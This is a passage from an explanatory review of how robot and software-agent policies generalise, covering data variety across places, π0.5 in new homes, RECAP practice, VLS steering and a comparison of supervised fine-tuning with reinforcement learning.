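Gaining the last few percentage points would take far more data. The mouse policy scored 0.933 with 32 places, and the fitted formula predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places, about 37 times as many. At 50 demonstrations per place, that is nearly 60,000 demonstrations. The prediction is uncertain because the researchers fitted the formula to only six points and haven't tested it at that scale.

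Besides demonstrations from the 32 places, the pouring policy needed a large image network that had already learned from other pictures. Lin and colleagues trained this network further on the demonstrations. The policy scored 0.90 with the earlier training and 0.03 when the same network was used without it.

Each policy had only one task, and the scene never contained a second object of the same kind as the target. The robot therefore didn't have to use an instruction to choose between two cups, a choice that many vision-language-action models get wrong. Lin and colleagues left new tasks out of the study because they expected them to require data from thousands of tasks.

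### Cleaning homes that were not in the training data

In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested a single model on several household tasks in homes that were not in its training data. The model, also called π0.5, lost much of its performance in the simulated tests described earlier.

The model's training had two stages. The most relevant data were about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled, two-armed robots doing housework in about 100 homes. But in the first stage, 97.6% of the training examples came from other sources, including robot arms fixed in place in other homes, various robots in laboratories, and images from the web with captions or questions. The model also learned to divide a command such as "clean the bedroom" into steps such as "pick up the pillow".

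The second stage concentrated on household data and added examples in which people directed the robot one step at a time. This resembles Dominey's spoken commands, but instead of storing a fixed sequence, the model learned to choose the next step from what its cameras showed and then produce the movements for that step. These examples of cooperation made up only about 11% of the data for choosing steps on the wheeled robots, but the model, which was trained mostly on demonstrations, performed significantly worse without them.

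Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes and in mock kitchens and bedrooms. In the real homes, the robot put dishes in a sink, an item in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. The researchers report that it succeeded consistently in each home, on tasks that often took two to five minutes.

The robot earned points for each step it completed. With four dishes, for example, it got one point for picking up each dish and another for putting it in the sink. A robot that put away three dishes and left the fourth would score 75%, although it hadn't finished the job. The scores therefore can't be compared directly with the success rates in the simulated tests.

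The researchers measured the effect of variety by training versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version trained on the same number of distinct examples, so those with more locations did not have more data. The average score generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a control that had also trained on data from the test homes.

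This comparison is better evidence of transfer than a high score would be. If an unfamiliar home caused a large loss, the control should have performed clearly better. But the standard tests had only about 40 attempts per model, so they could have missed a modest difference. The result also doesn't mean that either model always succeeded, since both may have made the same mistakes.

The other data sources were necessary too. Versions trained only on recordings from the wheeled robots did significantly worse, even when those recordings came from the test homes. A robot trained only on many demonstrations from a family's own kitchen might therefore still do worse than one trained on varied data from elsewhere.

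### Unfamiliar objects and narrow retraining

In another test, the robot had to put a named object in a drawer. It had five to choose from (a funnel, a pill bottle, a grill lighter, a small lighter and safety goggles), and its training had included none of these kinds of object. The researchers put the target farther away than the others, so a robot that ignored the instruction should have chosen correctly no more than about 20% of the time. The company's own summary, Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), gives these results:

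| Training data | Chose the named object | Put it in the drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All sources | 94% | 94% |
| Without web data | 80% | 74% |
| Without laboratory data from other robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without fixed robots in other homes | 33% | 31% |

Web data helped the model recognise unfamiliar things, but recordings from more homes mattered most, even though they came from a different type of robot.

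The 94% is hard to reconcile with Jiang and colleagues' experiment, in which π0.5 went for a newly named object in at most 13% of attempts in familiar simulated scenes. A likely explanation is the further training that researchers give a model before such a test. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2026) suggest in *VLS* that training on robot data ties a model's understanding of space to particular scenes. If every demonstration of a scene has the same target, the model can go back to a shortcut that its earlier, more varied training had discouraged. Nobody has tested this directly by giving the same model both kinds of training and comparing the results on the same tasks.

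π0.5 still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cabinets that were hard for the robot to open. Its arm sometimes hid the spill it was supposed to wipe, and it sometimes opened and closed a drawer repeatedly while putting things away. The four main household tasks were also part of its training, so the homes were new but the tasks were not. Physical Intelligence writes that the aim was to work in new settings rather than to learn new skills.

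### Practice after imitation

A policy that only imitates is limited by its demonstrations, including their pace. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe a way for a robot to improve on a copied policy through practice. Their method, called RECAP, works as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task. A person records whether each attempt succeeded, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct it.
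2. A second network, called a value function, learns to estimate how many steps remain until the task is finished.
3. The program uses these estimates to judge whether the robot's actions brought it closer to success than expected.
4. The policy trains on all the data, with each action labelled as positive or negative. When the robot works, it receives the positive label and so tends to produce the better kind of action.

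Each step costs 1 point, and a failed attempt incurs a large additional penalty. The value V(o) of an observation is therefore minus the expected number of remaining steps, unless the attempt is likely to fail. The judgement in the third step is called the advantage. Over N steps, it is

A = (rewards over the N steps) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ),

where oₜ is the observation at the start and oₜ₊ₙ the one N steps later.

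Suppose the arm is carrying a cup and the value function predicts that the task will take 100 more steps. Fifty steps later, the value function predicts 30 more. The advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = 20, so the arm is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. If instead the cup has slipped and the new prediction is 80 more steps, the advantage is −50 − 80 + 100 = −30. The program labels an action positive if its advantage is above a threshold chosen for the task.

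Unlike DAgger, this method doesn't need an expert to supply the right action for every state, because the robot also learns from its own good and bad attempts. The method always labels human corrections as positive. Amin and colleagues find corrections useful for fixing large mistakes, but note that a person taking over disrupts the task and that even experts correct inconsistently. Corrections also do little for overall speed, which practice can improve.

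The researchers tested the method on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. For espresso and varied laundry, the number of successful attempts per hour more than doubled, and the failure rate fell by more than half. In a longer trial, the robot made espresso for 13 hours.

These gains are on tasks the robot had practised, and the evidence from new places is much weaker. Amin and colleagues also had the robot fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. This shows that the practised skill could work elsewhere, but to show that practice helped it transfer, the researchers would have to run the policy from before practice in the same home. The model had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, so it might have worked in the new home without practice.

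Practice can leave a policy very specialised. SimpleVLA-RL, trained partly with reinforcement learning, nearly mastered LIBERO but failed in most of Xiao and colleagues' new scenarios, though their strict time limit may partly explain the failures. Practice exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails during practice, and a robot that always practises with the cup on the left is rewarded for going left.

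### Who measured the newest results?

Developers often report the most impressive results themselves. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence announced that it had solved a series of very difficult handling tasks by fine-tuning its latest model. In March 2026, it presented a memory system that it says enables complex tasks longer than ten minutes. This addresses a weakness of π0.5, which had limited memory for details such as where it had put an object. But a robot can remember more or handle objects more skilfully without getting better at unfamiliar scenes.

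Among the 2026 results for changed scenes, ΔWAM's very high score with new starting poses also comes from the model's own developers. When Xiao and colleagues compared 12 models, however, even the best, π0.5, failed more than half the time on new types of task.

### Steering a policy while it acts

VLS, a method from Liu and colleagues, changes a robot's planned movements while the robot is working, without changing the policy. It is meant for cases where the robot has learned the right skill but uses it in the wrong place or on the wrong object.

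A vision-language model first identifies the objects relevant to the instruction. Other programs outline these objects in the camera image and use depth measurements to represent them as a few points in space. The vision-language model then divides the task into stages and writes a short reward program for each. For placing a cup, the program might score a planned movement by how close it brings the cup to the shelf and how far it stays from a vase.

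The reward then influences how the policy generates actions. If a flow-matching policy predicts the direction v towards an action sequence A, VLS changes it to

v + κ∇R(A),

where R(A) is the reward for the planned actions, ∇R(A) is the direction in which it rises fastest, and κ sets the strength of the correction. If somebody moves the vase into the arm's usual path, the correction pushes the plan away from it at each sampling step.

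The system generates several plans at once, keeps them from becoming too similar early on, and copies the ones with high rewards while dropping others. It reduces κ as the robot makes progress, so the original policy has more control over delicate movements such as the final grasp. If the reward falls too low, the system can repeat a stage.

Liu and colleagues tested VLS with a version of π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, using 20 attempts per task.

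| What changed | Success without VLS | Success with VLS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The task | 23.1% | 38.5% |
| The objects' positions | 24.3% | 35.1% |
| Average | 23.7% | 36.8% |

Success rose by an average of 13 percentage points, but nearly two-thirds of attempts still failed. The benefit also varied widely. When objects moved, success rose from 16% to 45% in one group of tasks but only from 41% to 42% in another.

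VLS did much better on CALVIN, another set of simulated tasks, where it steered a diffusion policy. It succeeded 94% of the time at moving cubes and 87% of the time with things like drawers and switches, which was 7.4 and 9.6 times the original policy's success rate. Those ratios imply that the original policy succeeded only about 13% and 9% of the time. The size of its lead over earlier steering methods is less clear, because the paper gives it as 15 to 25 points in one place and up to 31 in another.

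On a real robot, π0.5 failed completely when a mug it had never seen replaced a banana, while VLS scored 40% over 20 trials. Liu and colleagues describe this as success in 40% of trials, but they gave half credit for grasping the right object, so the score could come from eight complete successes or from 16 correct grasps with no mug placed on the plate.

VLS needs no new demonstrations or training, but generating and correcting several plans makes the robot slower to respond. It also depends on a reward written by a model, so it can push the robot in the wrong direction if the reward leaves something out. And because it works by adjusting movements the policy can already produce, a reward for opening a door probably won't be enough if the policy has never learned to turn a round handle.

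### Software agents under altered rules

Software agents allow a cleaner comparison of imitation and practice, because a program can change a rule and check every answer. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same 11-billion-parameter model, which can process text and images. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers, so it is the counterpart of behaviour cloning.

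The first task was a card game in which the model had to combine four numbers into 24, using each exactly once. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the instructions stated the new rule. For example, a king, an 8, a 5 and a 1 make 24 under the old rule as 10 + 8 + 5 + 1. Under the new rule, that sum is 27, and a correct answer is (13 − 8) × 5 − 1.

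The second task was to follow directions to a destination in a real city. The model learned to move with compass directions such as "north", then had to use relative ones such as "left". Each task had a text-only version and a version with images. The table shows performance under the new rules. For navigation, it gives the share of individual steps that were correct, not the share of routes completed.

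| Task under the new rule | Starting point | After fine-tuning on examples | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Fine-tuning on examples made the model worse in all four tests, while reinforcement learning made it better. Both methods trained the model on only one rule, so a greater variety of rules cannot explain the difference. The fine-tuned model resembles a robot that goes to the usual object when the instruction names a different one.

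The drop in navigation may overstate how poorly the model understands routes, because a model that has learned to answer only with compass directions will fail whenever it has to answer "left" or "right", even if it understands the route. In the card game, reinforcement learning raised the success rate by only 3 to 3.5 percentage points, and the model still failed about 85% of the time.

Chu and colleagues also changed the images. They trained the model on black cards and tested it on red ones, or trained it to navigate in one city and tested it in others. Reinforcement learning again transferred better, and on a standard navigation test it raised the best result from 44.0% to 77.8%. They found that it also improved the model's ability to recognise the cards.

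Reinforcement learning still depended on imitation, however, because the model first needed some fine-tuning on examples to give answers in a usable format. The model could also revise an answer after feedback from the checking program, and allowing more revisions improved transfer. Robots usually can't retry a task so easily, for example after dropping a cup.

A later paper, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), accepts that fine-tuning on examples tends to generalise less well than reinforcement learning, and proposes filtering the training examples to narrow the gap. It also cites evidence that fine-tuning relatively small models on another model's answers can match or beat reinforcement learning at reasoning. The advantage that Chu and colleagues found may therefore depend partly on the examples they used, as well as the training method.

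### Which failures do these remedies address?

Each remedy works on a different cause of failure, so improving one may do little for the others.

| Remedy | Failure it mainly addresses | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations from more places | Shortcuts tied to one scene, and unfamiliar objects or layouts | For one simple task, 32 places and about 1,600 demonstrations. For housework, 400 hours in about 100 homes, plus much more data from other sources |
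| Practice on the robot | Compounding error, slow work and repeated mistakes on a known task | Robot time, a human judgement of every attempt and some expert corrections |
| Steering with VLS | A known skill used on the wrong object or in the wrong place | No new demonstrations, but depth measurements and more computing during the task |
| Reinforcement learning for software agents | Answers memorised under one rule | Many attempts and a program that can check them |

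The simplest remedy can require fairly little human work. According to Lin and colleagues, four people recorded the data for both towel folding and unplugging chargers in one afternoon. But their method needs new recordings for every task, so at that rate the same four people would need about 50 afternoons to record data for a hundred such skills. Harder tasks may need more than 50 demonstrations per place.

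Practice is harder to spread over many homes, because the robot has to be there and someone has to judge its attempts. Practising in varied kitchens could still help skills transfer, as varied practice did in Overcooked, but the espresso and laundry experiments don't test this. None of these experiments test whether a robot can adapt to a new partner's wishes, either. For example, a robot trained in 100 homes may find the cups in a new home but put them on a shelf their owner can't reach.
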